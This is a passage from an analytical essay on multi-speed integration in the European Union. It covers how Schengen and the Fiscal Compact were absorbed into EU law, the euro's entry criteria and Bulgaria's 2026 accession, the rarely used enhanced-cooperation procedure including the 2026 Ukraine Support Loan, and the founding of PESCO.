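Neither the number of participants nor their stated intentions explain the difference. The Fiscal Compact began with a larger share of EU members than Schengen had when it was absorbed into EU law. The Schengen states declared that their convention would serve as a basis for EU rules, and the parties to the Fiscal Compact promised to take steps to bring its substance into EU law within five years. They missed that deadline by more than six years. When the EU reformed its budget rules in 2024, the legislators stated in the preamble that the reform incorporated the Compact's substance. But they had revised that substance considerably, since the new rules rely mainly on a spending path for each country.

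Timing helped Schengen. Governments were already negotiating a general treaty revision in 1996 and 1997, and the two outsiders were satisfied with opt-outs that required very little of the insiders. No comparable revision has taken place since the Lisbon Treaty. But this cannot be the whole reason the ESM and the Fiscal Compact remain separate treaties, since the Commission designed its 2017 proposals to work without a treaty change and they still failed.

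Money and control probably matter more. Schengen consisted mostly of rules, and the insiders gained from the backing of the EU's courts and legislature. The ESM is a pool of national money, and the countries that supply it have kept tight control. In Germany, parliament must approve any vote that commits the country to a new loan. The Commission's plan would have kept votes weighted by capital but let an 85 per cent majority approve rescue loans in general, not just in emergencies. Smaller creditor countries such as the Netherlands and Finland would have lost their veto for no obvious gain.

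The Prüm Convention also fits this explanation. Seven members signed it in 2005 to exchange DNA profiles, fingerprints and vehicle data, and in 2008 the Council made most of it EU law for all members. Like Schengen, it concerned police and borders and required no large common fund. But these are only a handful of cases, and the ESM differs from Schengen in several ways at once, so a future government could prove the explanation wrong.

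### Whether a vanguard pulls everyone in

Supporters of side treaties often cite Schengen to argue that a small group can start alone and the rest will follow. Schengen has grown to 30 countries, 26 of them EU members, according to EUR-Lex, although that count includes Cyprus, where border checks continue.

The way the 26 joined supports the argument less strongly. Five founded the area, and eight more signed between 1990 and 1996, when they were free to stay out. Those eight are the best evidence that Schengen attracted outsiders. The remaining 13 joined the EU in 2004 or later, when accepting Schengen had become a condition of membership. Many of them wanted open borders anyway, but their accession doesn't show how many would have signed if they had been offered Ireland's terms. Britain, whose opposition had made a side treaty necessary, stayed out for 35 years and then left the EU. Ireland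 is still outside, largely because of its open border with the United Kingdom.

The ESM is open only to countries that use the euro, and it has grown from 17 members to 21 only because four more countries adopted the currency. The Fiscal Compact has spread further. Croatia and the Czech Republic joined later, and all 27 current EU members are now parties. However, parties without the euro may decide whether the budget rules bind them, and several have decided that they do not. Britain, the reason the Compact was made a separate treaty, never signed it.

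The states that went ahead therefore won over others that were undecided, unready or applying for EU membership, but had no visible effect on Britain, the determined opponent. Even so, if the five founding Schengen states had waited for British consent in 1985, there would probably have been no border-free area for the others to join.

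## The euro's entry criteria and the members outside it

Unlike Schengen, whose founders chose one another, the euro is open to any EU member that meets conditions governments fixed in advance. The EU treaties commit every member except Denmark to adopting the currency. On paper, this entry by criteria is the purest form of multi-speed integration, because the goal is common and a state's own performance decides how long it waits. Eleven countries adopted the euro in 1999 and ten have followed, most recently Bulgaria in January 2026. Six of the EU's 27 members remain outside, only some of them because they are not ready.

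### The conditions, and how Bulgaria met them

Countries that share a currency give up their own interest rates and exchange rates. If one of them borrows recklessly or lets prices rise too fast, the others bear part of the cost. The governments that negotiated the Maastricht Treaty therefore wanted evidence of low inflation and sound budgets before a country joined.

Two of the limits move with the performance of other members. Take the three EU countries with the lowest inflation, and call their inflation rates p₁, p₂ and p₃ and their long-term government borrowing rates r₁, r₂ and r₃. A candidate passes if

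inflation ≤ (p₁ + p₂ + p₃)/3 + 1.5

interest rate ≤ (r₁ + r₂ + r₃)/3 + 2

Inflation here is the rise in the average price level of the past twelve months over that of the twelve months before. The three benchmark countries do not have to use the euro.

The budget limits are a deficit of 3 per cent of GDP and a debt of 60 per cent. Legally, though, a country meets the budget condition if the Council has not declared its deficit excessive, and a larger debt is acceptable if it is "sufficiently diminishing and approaching the reference value at a satisfactory pace". The country must also have spent at least two years in the exchange-rate mechanism, ERM II, which ties its currency to the euro within a band, without devaluing or coming under severe strain. Its laws must make the central bank independent and forbid the bank to finance the government.

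Bulgaria asked for an assessment in February 2025. The results appear in the ECB's *Convergence Report, June 2025* (2025), which the European Central Bank (ECB) produced alongside a parallel report from the Commission:

| Condition | Limit | Bulgaria |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | (1.2 + 1.3 + 1.4)/3 + 1.5 = 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Long-term interest rate | (2.8 + 2.9 + 3.7)/3 + 2 = 5.1% | 3.9% |
| Deficit, 2024 | 3% of GDP | 3.0% |
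| Debt, 2024 | 60% of GDP | 24.1% |
| Exchange rate | Two years in ERM II without severe tensions | Member since July 2020, no deviation |
| National law | Compatible with the treaties | Compatible |

The benchmark countries were Ireland, Finland and Italy. Bulgaria passed easily on debt and interest rates, but only barely on inflation and the deficit. It had hoped to join in 2024, but inflation held it back, according to Agence Europe's *Bulgaria on course to become twenty-first country in euro area*. Economic.bg's *Eurostat confirms* reported that Bulgaria's average inflation reached 2.8 per cent in June 2025, after the favourable reports, which was exactly that month's limit.

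Timing helped Bulgaria pass the inflation test. Its annual inflation fell from 4.0 per cent in March 2025 to 2.8 per cent in April, the last month of the test, largely because hospital services became much cheaper. Without that drop, its twelve-month average would have been 0.1 points higher, which was its entire margin. The Commission was forecasting inflation of 3.6 per cent for 2025 as a whole, but the ECB applies the criteria to actual data, not forecasts. Still, admitting Bulgaria carried little risk, because it had tied its currency to the German mark in 1997 and then to the euro, and so had long lived with an interest-rate policy made in Frankfurt.

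### Who judges

After the two reports, the Commission makes a proposal. The euro countries then give the Council a recommendation by qualified majority, and the Council also decides by qualified majority. Austria, which had kept Bulgaria waiting for Schengen, therefore could not have blocked this decision alone.

A single euro country has more power at an earlier stage, when a currency enters ERM II. Entry requires agreement among the euro countries' finance ministers, the ECB and the countries already in the mechanism, and they have used this stage to add conditions that are not in the treaty. They had Bulgaria place its largest banks under ECB supervision when it entered ERM II, and it also promised reforms in areas such as insolvency law and the management of state-owned companies. The European Commission's *Convergence Report 2025 on Bulgaria* (2025) describes such upfront commitments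 as a "reinforced approach". Bulgaria had still not met all of them in 2025. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, had put the country on its "grey list" in October 2023, and the ECB urged faster progress, but neither stopped Bulgaria from joining the euro.

The formulas also leave room for judgment. The ECB and the Commission may drop a country from the inflation benchmark as an "outlier" if its inflation is far below the euro average for exceptional reasons, and the ECB acknowledges that it does not identify outliers mechanically. Such exclusions decided the outcome for Croatia in 2022. Malta and Portugal had the lowest inflation that spring, at 2.1 and 2.6 per cent. Had they been counted along with France, at 3.2 per cent, the limit would have been about 4.1 per cent. The assessors excluded both, which raised the limit to 4.9 per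 cent, and Croatia passed with 4.7. There was a case for the exclusion, since an energy shock had scattered inflation rates across Europe.

### Lenient in 1998, strict in 2006

When the Council chose the first euro countries in May 1998, eight of the eleven had debts above the limit of 60 per cent of GDP. Applying the limit strictly would have produced a currency union of France, Finland and Luxembourg. Most of the eight were only slightly over it, but Belgium and Italy owed about 122 per cent each. They qualified because their debts were falling. Belgium's had fallen by 13 points in four years, a pace that would have brought it to 60 per cent in about two decades. Italy's had fallen by about 3 points in three years, a pace that would have taken more than fifty years to reach the limit, and its debt has never since been below 100 per cent.

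Governments also made their deficits look smaller for the test year. Italy levied a special "tax for Europe", and France counted a one-off payment it received from France Télécom for taking over the company's pension obligations. These measures were public, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, accepted the French one. Greece, however, was admitted on figures that were later corrected. The Council approved its entry in June 2000 on the basis of a reported 1999 deficit below 2 per cent, but in 2004, after a new Greek government had reviewed the accounts, Eurostat put that deficit at 3.4 per cent. By then Greeks had been using euro notes for almost three years, and the treaties contain no procedure for reversing an admission.

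Lithuania applied to adopt the euro in 2006 with a small deficit and a debt below 20 per cent of GDP, but its inflation was 2.7 per cent, just above the limit of 2.6. The limit was based on inflation in Sweden, Finland and Poland, of which only Finland used the euro. Lithuania would have passed if the benchmark had included only euro countries. It did not adopt the euro until 2015.

The assessors could defend the refusal because they expected Lithuanian inflation to rise, and in 2008 it exceeded 10 per cent. But they also expected Bulgaria's to rise, and Bulgaria qualified because its inflation was 0.1 points under its limit, while Lithuania's was 0.1 points over. Size and history probably explain the contrast with 1998 better than economics does. Excluding Italy and Belgium, both founding members of the Community, would have made the euro a different project, while excluding Lithuania had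 very little effect on the countries already in it.

### What a numerical test can screen for

Fixed numerical criteria have advantages. A candidate knows what it must do, can show its voters why a budget cut is necessary, and can hold existing members to their own rules. Romania had no such protection against new objections while it waited to join Schengen. The prospect of adopting the euro also led governments across southern Europe to cut their deficits sharply in the 1990s.

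The entry criteria are poor predictors of how a country will fare inside the euro. In 2007 Ireland's public debt was about a quarter of GDP and Spain's little more than a third, and both governments were running surpluses. They would have passed the budget tests comfortably, yet both later needed rescue loans because their banks had lent recklessly. The criteria contain no limit on private debt. The EU has partly filled this gap with a separate procedure for identifying economic imbalances, and the ECB now holds that a country in the most serious stage of that procedure can hardly be considered ready for the euro.

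The inflation and interest-rate criteria also have problems of their own. Prices in poorer countries tend to rise faster as incomes catch up, unless the currency appreciates. Lithuania and Bulgaria had both fixed their currencies to the euro, so the whole adjustment had to come through inflation. The fixed rates that helped them meet the exchange-rate criterion therefore made the inflation criterion harder to meet. The interest-rate criterion measures what investors expect. After Hungary's election in April 2026, its long-term rate fell by half a percentage point in two days, according to the ECB's *Convergence Report, June 2026* (2026). If investors believe that a country will soon adopt the euro, they accept lower interest, which helps the country qualify.

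The deeper weakness is that existing members lose most of their leverage once a country joins. Before entry, they can refuse it membership. Afterwards, they can open an excessive-deficit procedure, which can lead to fines if a euro country persists, but the Council has never fined one for its deficit. In November 2003 the finance ministers suspended the procedure against France and Germany, and in 2016 the Council set the fines for Spain and Portugal at zero. Ministers who judge a colleague's budget know that their own may be next. France helped to set the inflation benchmark in June 2026 but would have failed the entry test itself, because it had been under an excessive-deficit procedure since 2024.

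The euro crisis gave euro members new leverage, since a country that needs a rescue loan must accept conditions, but this leverage applies only to countries already in trouble. An organization that wants to influence its members' conduct after they join would need benefits it can still withhold, such as annual funding or access to shared facilities.

### Unable, unwilling or exempt

Because of its opt-out, nobody assesses Denmark unless it asks, and its voters rejected the euro in 2000. For the other five outsiders, the ECB's 2026 report gives the position on each number, and a Eurobarometer poll from April and May, which appears in CDE Almería's *El informe de convergencia examina los avances de los Estados miembros*, gives public support for the euro:

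| Country | Inflation within 2.7%? | Interest rate (limit 5.1%) | Deficit, 2025 (limit 3%) | Debt, 2025 (limit 60%) | Public support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | 2.6% | 1.3% | 35.1% | 51% |
| Czech Republic | Yes | 4.5% | 2.1% | 44.3% | 42% |
| Poland | No | 5.4% | 7.3% | 59.7% | 43% |
| Romania | No | 6.7% | 7.9% | 59.3% | 65% |
| Hungary | No | 6.7% | 4.7% | 74.6% | 80% |

The public is divided or sceptical about the euro in the two countries that meet all four numerical criteria, and support is strongest in two countries that fail most of them. None of the five countries belongs to ERM II or has fully adapted its laws for euro membership.

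Hungary and Romania come closest to the kind of member the design assumes, one that is willing to join but slow to qualify. Hungary's government aims to meet the conditions by 2030 (Gaál, 2026, *Hungary Sets 2030 Euro Readiness Goal in Growth and Deficit Plan*), and in November it was still working on an adoption timetable it could keep (Budapest Business Journal, 2026, *Hungary Seeks Credible Euro Adoption Timetable*). Romania has until 2030 just to correct its excessive deficit. Poland does not meet the numerical criteria, and its government faces little public pressure to improve its figures.

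Sweden joined the EU in 1995 without an opt-out, so the treaty obliges it to adopt the euro. In a 2003 referendum, 55.9 per cent of voters rejected the euro and 42.0 per cent supported it. Sweden has since avoided meeting the entry criteria by staying out of ERM II, which a country enters only if it applies. The Czech Republic benefits from the same gap. An entry criterion that a state can fail on purpose therefore works as an opt-out. The Commission has never taken Sweden to court, probably because euro members have little to gain from admitting a country whose voters were forced in.

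Sweden has reopened the question of whether to adopt the euro. On 4 December 2026 Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson told parliament that a commission would study the advantages and disadvantages, according to Xinhua's *Sweden to study whether to adopt euro* (2026). The government has set no date for a referendum or for entry, and its four parties hold only 136 of 349 seats, as Pedersen pointed out in *Will Sweden join the euro?* (2026). One of the four, the Liberals, wants a referendum in 2030.

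Polls differ on Swedish support for the euro. In Eurobarometer, 51 per cent of Swedes generally favoured introducing the currency. When Statistics Sweden asked in May how people would vote if a referendum on replacing the krona were held that day, only 28.7 per cent said they would vote for the euro and 52.1 per cent against. The second question is the better guide to a referendum, and on that evidence Sweden is not close to joining.

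### Decisions made without the outsiders

Since 1998 the finance ministers of the euro countries have met as the Eurogroup, usually the day before all the EU's finance ministers meet in the Council. The Eurogroup is informal and cannot adopt laws, but once its members have settled a matter, they are unlikely to reopen it in the Council for ministers from countries outside the euro. The euro countries have partly addressed this by inviting those ministers to some Eurogroup discussions, including those on banking.

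The banking union, created in response to the euro crisis, made the division more concrete. Since November 2014 the ECB has directly supervised the largest banks in the euro countries. An EU member outside the euro may join through "close cooperation", as Bulgaria and Croatia did in 2020, but it must accept ECB supervision without a seat on the ECB's Governing Council, which has the final word. This disadvantage was temporary for Bulgaria and Croatia, which were on their way to the euro, but it would be permanent for a country that means to keep its own currency. No outsider has taken part since Bulgaria adopted the euro. Britain, which had a large financial centre, was worried about the new bloc and obtained a double-majority voting rule in the EU's banking regulator. It also sought wider guarantees in its 2016 settlement with the EU.

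The sharpest conflict concerned clearing houses. A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller of a financial contract and covers the loss if either defaults. Clearing houses in London handled a large share of the world's euro contracts. In July 2011 the ECB published a policy that clearing houses with large amounts of euro business should be located in the euro area. Its concern was serious, because only the ECB could supply unlimited euros to a clearing house that ran short in a crisis, and it had no authority over firms in London. For Britain, the policy meant that firms would have to leave the country because it did not use the euro, in what was supposed to be a single market.

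Britain sued the ECB in case T-496/11. Sweden supported Britain, while France and Spain supported the ECB. In March 2015 the EU's General Court annulled the location requirement on a narrow ground. The ECB's statute lets it regulate "clearing and payment systems", and the judges held that this covers the clearing of payments but not of securities. They did not need to decide whether the policy discriminated against outsiders. They noted that the ECB could ask the EU's legislators to widen its powers. It did so in 2017, after Britain voted to leave the EU, but withdrew the request in 2019. A change in the statute could therefore have removed Britain's protection, and the euro countries had enough votes in the Council to approve one.

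### Whether euro countries outvote the rest

The members outside the euro fear being outvoted by the euro countries. When the current qualified-majority rule took effect in November 2014, the euro countries met both of its thresholds by themselves. Today they are 21 of 27 members with about four fifths of the population, and the six outsiders fall well short of the 35 per cent of the population they would need to block a law. If the euro countries agreed on a position in the Eurogroup and then all voted for it, the outsiders' votes could not change the result.

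Voting records in the Council do not show a clear divide between euro members and outsiders. The political scientists Simon Hix and Sara Hagemann compared how often each government was on the losing side. Britain's share rose from 2.6 per cent of votes between 2004 and 2009 to 12.3 per cent between 2009 and 2015, by far the highest of any member. The next most frequent losers, at about 5 per cent, were Germany and Austria, which both use the euro, rather than other countries outside it. When ministers backed a cap on bankers' bonuses in 2013, none of the other outsiders sided with Britain, which stood alone. Britain's defeats seem to have more to do with its unusual preferences than with being outside the euro.

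Votes are a limited test, however, because ministers usually negotiate until nearly everyone agrees. A government that expects to lose may accept a small concession instead of recording its opposition, and a bloc that had settled everything beforehand could leave little trace in the voting record. Daniel Naurin and Rutger Lindahl studied influence at that earlier stage by asking national officials whom they cooperated with most in the Council's working groups. Britain, Sweden and Denmark ranked among the most sought-after partners, so staying out of the euro had not isolated them. But the study appeared in 2010, before the crisis reforms gave the euro countries much more to decide among themselves.

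The euro countries came closest to acting as a bloc in July 2015, when Greece needed about €7 billion within days. The quickest source was a fund guaranteed by the budget of the whole EU, although leaders had agreed in 2010 not to use it again for euro rescues. Britain and other countries outside the euro objected that their taxpayers should not carry the risk. The euro countries had enough votes to use the fund anyway, and they did, but they first gave the outsiders the protection they cared about most, collateral against any loss. The EU soon wrote that protection into law. Britain was then preparing a referendum on leaving the EU, which gave the others an extra reason to be generous. The six countries now outside the euro may not have that kind of leverage.

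## Enhanced cooperation and why it is rarely used

Governments wrote the euro's terms into a treaty that every member had to ratify. For an ordinary law, a smaller group of members can instead use enhanced cooperation, which lets them work through the EU's institutions. The procedure has existed since the Amsterdam Treaty took effect in 1999, but members did not use it until 2010. They have completed only five projects with it.

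### The procedure

The main conditions are in Article 20 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*. The details are in Articles 326 to 334 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, under *Part Six Institutional and Financial Provisions*. Usually the Commission has already proposed a law for all members and the Council has failed to agree on it. The willing members then go through four steps:

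1. At least nine of them send the Commission a request that specifies the scope and objectives of their cooperation. The Commission either makes a proposal to the Council or explains why it will not.
2. The European Parliament must consent.
3. The Council authorizes the group by qualified majority, with all members voting. It may do so only as a last resort, when the EU as a whole cannot reach the objectives within a reasonable period.
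4. The Commission proposes the law itself, and the group adopts it under the normal procedure for that subject. Every member may join the discussion, but only the participants vote.

The third step lets the other governments get around a veto, because they can outvote the objecting government when they ask for permission to go ahead without it.

The participating countries pay for the cooperation, except for the EU institutions' administrative costs, unless all EU members agree to share the expense. Any member may join later if it accepts the laws the group has already adopted and meets any conditions in the Council's authorization. The Commission has four months to confirm a new participant. Countries that join the EU do not have to accept the group's laws.

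A group of members using enhanced cooperation may not distort competition, discriminate in trade between members or act in fields that belong to the EU alone, such as monetary policy. The group must also stay within the powers that the treaties already give the EU. *The Instrument of Enhanced Cooperation* (Böttner, 2022) explains that a group could otherwise build a second union that the other members had never agreed to. Members also cannot use the procedure to loosen existing rules, so it could not have provided the special terms that Britain sought before its 2016 referendum.

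Enhanced cooperation in foreign policy follows a different procedure, which no group has ever used. The willing members apply to the Council, the EU's foreign policy chief and the Commission give opinions, and the Parliament is only informed. The Council must then authorize the group unanimously, so a government that has vetoed a policy can also veto the group that wants to pursue it.

### Five completed projects and one failure

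| Subject | Authorized | Law adopted | First participants | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law applicable to divorce | 2010 | 2010 | 14: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, France, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia, Spain | Lithuania, Greece and Estonia joined |
| Unitary patent | 2011 | 2012 | 25: all but Italy and Spain | Italy joined in 2015 |
| Financial transaction tax | 2013 | None | 11: Austria, Belgium, Estonia, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain | Estonia left |
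| Property of international couples | 2016 | 2016 | 18: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg, Malta, Netherlands, Portugal, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden | None |
| European Public Prosecutor's Office | 2017 | 2017 | 20: all but Britain, Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Malta, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden | Malta, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden joined |
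| Ukraine Support Loan | 2026 | 2026 | 24: all but the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia | None |

In a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, *EU support for Ukraine for 2026-2027*, Peters, Przetacznik and Maes (2026) count the loan as the fifth successful use of enhanced cooperation. That matches the table, since the transaction tax never became law.

The divorce rules determine which country's law a court applies when a couple has ties to several countries. Some northern governments did not want their courts to apply stricter foreign laws. Finland's justice minister, Tuija Brax, objected that Finnish courts were unfamiliar with fault-based divorce, according to Bruxelles2's *The first enhanced cooperation… on divorce?* (2008). Finland lost little by staying out, and the participants could apply the rules in their own courts without Finland.

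The unitary patent gives an inventor one patent for all the countries taking part. Member states had argued about it for a decade, and Spain and Italy rejected a language system based on English, French and German. When the other 25 went ahead, both countries sued. They argued, among other things, that the group was evading the unanimity rule and that the Council had not treated enhanced cooperation as a last resort.

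The Court of Justice rejected Spain and Italy's challenge in April 2013. It held that members may use the procedure where the treaties require unanimity, and that a deadlock can come from a lack of interest as well as disagreement over content. The participants were also free to adopt rules that Spain and Italy would have refused, as long as both could still join. A member that joins later must therefore accept terms that others have written. Italy joined in 2015, while Spain has stayed out. The patent also needed a new court, which governments created by a separate treaty, and the system opened only in June 2023, with 17 countries.

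The European Public Prosecutor's Office investigates and prosecutes crimes against the EU budget. The member states that founded it used a faster route to enhanced cooperation that the treaties provide for this subject. If a draft is blocked, a group of at least nine member states can take it to the European Council, and if the leaders fail to agree within four months, the group is automatically authorized to go ahead.

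The transaction tax failed because the participants could not agree. In 2013 the Commission proposed a tax of 0.1 per cent on trades in shares and bonds and 0.01 per cent on derivatives. Enhanced cooperation had removed the outsiders' vetoes, but EU tax law requires unanimity, so each of the eleven participants still had one. They argued for years over which trades to tax and how to divide the revenue, and a narrower Franco-German plan from 2019 did not end the dispute.

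Enhanced cooperation may next be used for rules on parenthood. On 4 December 2026 justice ministers recorded that they could not agree unanimously on a 2022 proposal to have member states recognize parenthood established in another, according to The Brussels Times' *EU nations divided on parenthood rules as 9 states signal own pact* (2026). The rules would affect inheritance and a parent's right to make medical decisions for a child. Hungary, Romania and Poland were among those opposed. A diplomat told NewsIreland.EU that supporters well outnumbered the required nine (*Ireland leads majority on parenthood rights*, 2026), but they still have to send the Commission a request.

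### The Ukraine Support Loan

By late 2025 Ukraine needed new funds by the second quarter of 2026. The Commission had proposed a loan based on the Russian central bank's frozen assets, but Belgium, which holds most of them, wanted the other members to share the risk without limit. On 18 December EU leaders agreed instead that the EU would borrow €90 billion on the markets and lend it to Ukraine for 2026 and 2027. Ukraine would repay the loan only after receiving reparations from Russia. *EU approves a $106B loan package to help Ukraine* (Cook, Spike and Janicek, 2026) reported that the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia agreed not to block the loan as long as they did not have to take part.

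The other 24 member states sent their request to the Commission on 20 December. Parliament consented in January by 499 votes to 135, with 24 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs approve "enhanced cooperation" for €90 billion EU support loan to Ukraine* (2026). The Council authorized the group on 29 January, 40 days after the request. The last-resort condition caused little delay, because national ambassadors established on 19 December that the EU as a whole could not agree in time, 16 days after the Commission had presented its proposals.

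The choice of legal basis also helped. Two thirds of the money was for Ukraine's defence industry, and Hungary could have vetoed the authorization under the foreign-policy route. The 24 instead used Article 212 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers economic and financial cooperation with non-members, so a qualified majority was enough.

They still had to find a guarantee for the lenders. For this they wanted to use the EU budget's "headroom", the gap between the spending limits in the EU's long-term budget and the larger amount that the EU may demand from its members. The plan therefore required three acts, with different voting rules in the Council:

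| Act | Votes needed in the Council | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation creating the loan | Qualified majority of the 24 | Adopted on 24 February |
| Change to the Ukraine Facility, an existing aid fund, so that it could pay out part of the money | Qualified majority of all 27 | Adopted on 24 February |
| Change to the long-term budget, to provide the guarantee and cover interest costs | All 27 | Blocked in February, adopted on 23 April |

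The Council of the EU's *Decision authorising enhanced cooperation on the establishment of a Loan for Ukraine* (2026) records that the plan depended on a unanimous budget amendment as well as a law adopted by the participating states. The Council was relying on the political agreement of 18 December to secure the unanimous vote.

The agreement lasted about two months. In late January Russian oil had stopped flowing to Hungary and Slovakia through the Druzhba pipeline, which crosses Ukraine. Ukraine blamed a Russian strike on a pumping station, while Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, who was campaigning for re-election, accused Ukraine of delaying the repairs. According to Peters and colleagues, Hungary and Slovakia both blocked the budget amendment over the oil dispute. *Oil for a loan* (2026), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, reports that Hungary alone blocked the loan and that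 Slovakia opposed only a new round of sanctions against Russia.

Orbán lost the election on 12 April. Ukraine resumed the oil deliveries ten days later, and Orbán's outgoing government lifted its veto. OSW considers the resumed deliveries the direct reason for lifting the veto, and suspects that Ukraine timed them for after the election. On 23 April the Council adopted the amendment and made €45 billion available for 2026 (EUbusiness, 2026). The delay was dangerous because Ukraine could have run short of money as early as June.

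Enhanced cooperation let the 24 create the loan through the EU's institutions and bind themselves to it, and the rule on costs spared the other three any expense. But the 24 could not guarantee the loan from the EU budget on their own, because the budget belonged to all 27 and the other three kept their vote on it. Exempting those three may even have made a veto easier to use for other purposes. Hungary owed nothing under the loan and had no share in managing it, so it could block the guarantee with little direct loss and demand something unrelated in return. In September 2026, the eleven governments that sought limits on foreign-policy vetoes also proposed that foreign-policy decisions not be linked to unrelated disputes, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

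A group that wants to be independent of the outsiders needs its own money. The 24 could have guaranteed the loan from their national budgets, which the Commission had suggested as a fallback for the frozen-assets loan if the budget amendment failed. That would have taken longer in countries where parliament must approve such guarantees. The euro countries accepted this burden when they gave the ESM its own capital.

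The Council did protect the 24 against members that might wait until the risk had passed. A country that joins later must cover its share of the guarantee for the whole loan, including any money that Ukraine received before the country joined.

### Why members use it so rarely

Enhanced cooperation is rarely used partly because member states seldom need it, since they adopt most EU legislation by qualified majority. Böttner observes that all the cases up to 2022 were in fields where the treaties require unanimity, and the objectors were unwilling rather than unable to take part. The same is true of the Ukraine loan, because its financing needed unanimity and the three states that stayed out did not want to share the liability. Five completed projects is a low number, but it should be compared with the number of proposals that required unanimity rather than with all EU legislation.

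Strict conditions explain some of the remaining cases. The unanimity rule is probably why enhanced cooperation has never been used in foreign policy. In 2012 the Commission proposed a common legal form for charitable foundations, and some members of the European Parliament wanted a smaller group to adopt it. Governments declined, partly because they doubted that the treaty article behind the proposal allowed enhanced cooperation. In other cases the conditions have been easy to meet. The Court did not require a perfect reason for the deadlock over the patent, and the Council took only about two weeks to conclude that there was a deadlock over the Ukraine loan.

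A side treaty is sometimes easier than enhanced cooperation, as with the Fiscal Compact and the ESM. But this explanation overlaps with the first, because governments may choose a side treaty when enhanced cooperation would not allow what they want. A side treaty offers little extra for private law on divorce or property, and member states used enhanced cooperation there.

The explanation that benefits leak to countries outside the group fits the tax cases best. In 2005 the Commission proposed changes to car taxes as part of its plan to cut carbon dioxide emissions, and a member of the European Parliament suggested that the willing countries adopt them alone. This did not happen, probably because, as Böttner suggests, the willing countries did not want to carry a burden that others refused. The countries that stayed out would also have benefited from lower emissions. The transaction tax had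 a similar problem, since trading might have moved to countries outside the group. By contrast, couples and inventors in the participating countries benefit from common divorce rules or a common patent even if some members stay out.

The Ukraine loan does not fit this explanation. If Ukraine holds out against Russia, Hungary and Slovakia become safer too, and the 24 participating states cannot withhold that benefit from them. The 24 went ahead anyway because they considered the loan urgent and because the three outsiders produce less than 5 per cent of the EU's output, so exempting them raised the others' share only slightly. Leakage probably deters a group more when the outsiders are large or can draw business away from it.

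Fear of division clearly mattered in 2014, when the Italian government, then chairing the Council, raised enhanced cooperation as a way to rescue a stalled law against discrimination on grounds such as religion, disability and sexual orientation. The Council refused, partly because it wanted basic rights protected consistently across the EU. Parenthood also concerns basic rights, but this time ministers have chosen to open the way for a smaller group.

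A wider worry is that the same countries will always form the core. Friends of Europe's *Defragmenting the Single Market through ‘Enhanced Cooperation’* describes how countries outside a core group resent having to follow its rules and sometimes turn to obstruction. Participation so far partly supports this worry. Eleven members take part in all five completed projects: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Slovenia. But every EU member takes part in at least two, and the core includes some of the EU's poorer members.

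Finally, enhanced cooperation may be rare because the threat of it is enough to make reluctant members agree, as the models of inner clubs predict. The best example is the European arrest warrant, which lets one member's courts have a suspect arrested and handed over by another. In 2001 Italy wanted to shorten the list of offences for which courts would no longer check that the act was a crime in both countries. The Commission and the Parliament called for the other members to go ahead without Italy, and Italy gave in under this pressure and criticism in the press.

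In two other apparent successes, concessions may have mattered more than the threat to proceed without the holdouts. The Commission raised the possibility of enhanced cooperation on energy taxes in 2001, but the members did not all agree until 2003, and the law they agreed on had many national exemptions. In 2020 Hungary and Poland blocked the EU's budget and pandemic recovery fund, and some politicians and academics proposed a fund without them. The two countries lifted their vetoes only after the other leaders had agreed to delay a new rule that tied EU payments to the rule of law.

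Nobody can count how often the threat to proceed without reluctant states has quietly worked, because there is no record of those cases. The completed projects show that the threat failed several times, since Spain, Finland and others preferred to be left out. It also had no force against Hungary over the Ukraine loan, because Hungary had asked to stay out.

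## PESCO and the choice between inclusive and ambitious defence cooperation

The EU treaties contain an easier route for defence than enhanced cooperation, which requires unanimity in foreign policy. The Council could set up Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO) by qualified majority, with any number of members, so no single government could stop the others from going ahead. The founders had to decide how much to demand of the states that joined.

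EU governments designing PESCO faced a trade-off between breadth and depth. A group that admits every state can require little commitment from its members, while one with high demands leaves out states that it may need. The smaller group may lack territory, since tanks travelling overland from France to Lithuania have to cross Poland, whether or not Poland supports the project. It may also lack money, since equipment gets cheaper when more armies order it, and consent, since the EU can't send soldiers on a mission if any government votes against it.

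PESCO's designers tried to avoid this choice by combining general commitments for all members with separate projects, in which smaller groups could do more.

### From a vanguard to near-universal membership

The *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* reserves PESCO for states "whose military capabilities fulfil higher criteria". The European Union's *Protocol on permanent structured cooperation* (2007) specified that by 2010 a member had to be able to supply a battle group, a unit of about 1,500 soldiers, or part of one. The unit had to be able to deploy within 5 to 30 days and stay for at least 30. *Permanent Structured Cooperation* (Fiott, Missiroli and Tardy, 2017) explains that negotiators in the early 2000s had the euro in mind as a precedent, with its measurable entry criteria and fixed timetable.

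The provisions took effect in 2009, and nobody used them for eight years. Enforcing them might have excluded few states, because by then most EU countries could contribute to a battle group. In 2010 Belgium, Hungary and Poland proposed an inclusive version of PESCO to prevent a "two-speed Europe" in defence, but the larger countries had lost interest.

Russia's annexation of Crimea, Britain's vote to leave the EU and Donald Trump's doubts about NATO revived the idea of PESCO. *PESCO at the Crossroads* (Hofer and Leuprecht, 2026) reports that France wanted an elite group with strict targets, while Germany wanted as many members as possible because it saw PESCO mainly as a tool of European integration. At a summit in July 2017, the two governments agreed that PESCO would be both "inclusive and ambitious". They turned the entry conditions into goals that members would work towards after joining,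 largely on their own timetables.

In their *Notification on Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO)* (2017), the joining states insisted that inclusiveness "must not lead to cooperation being levelled down", but they had given up the entry test that might have prevented this.

Of the 28 EU members at the time, 25 joined PESCO in December 2017. Britain stayed out because it was leaving the EU, Denmark because it had a defence opt-out, and Malta because it worried about its neutrality. Ireland and Austria, which are also neutral, joined. Denmark followed in 2023 after its voters ended the opt-out, so Malta is now the only member state outside.

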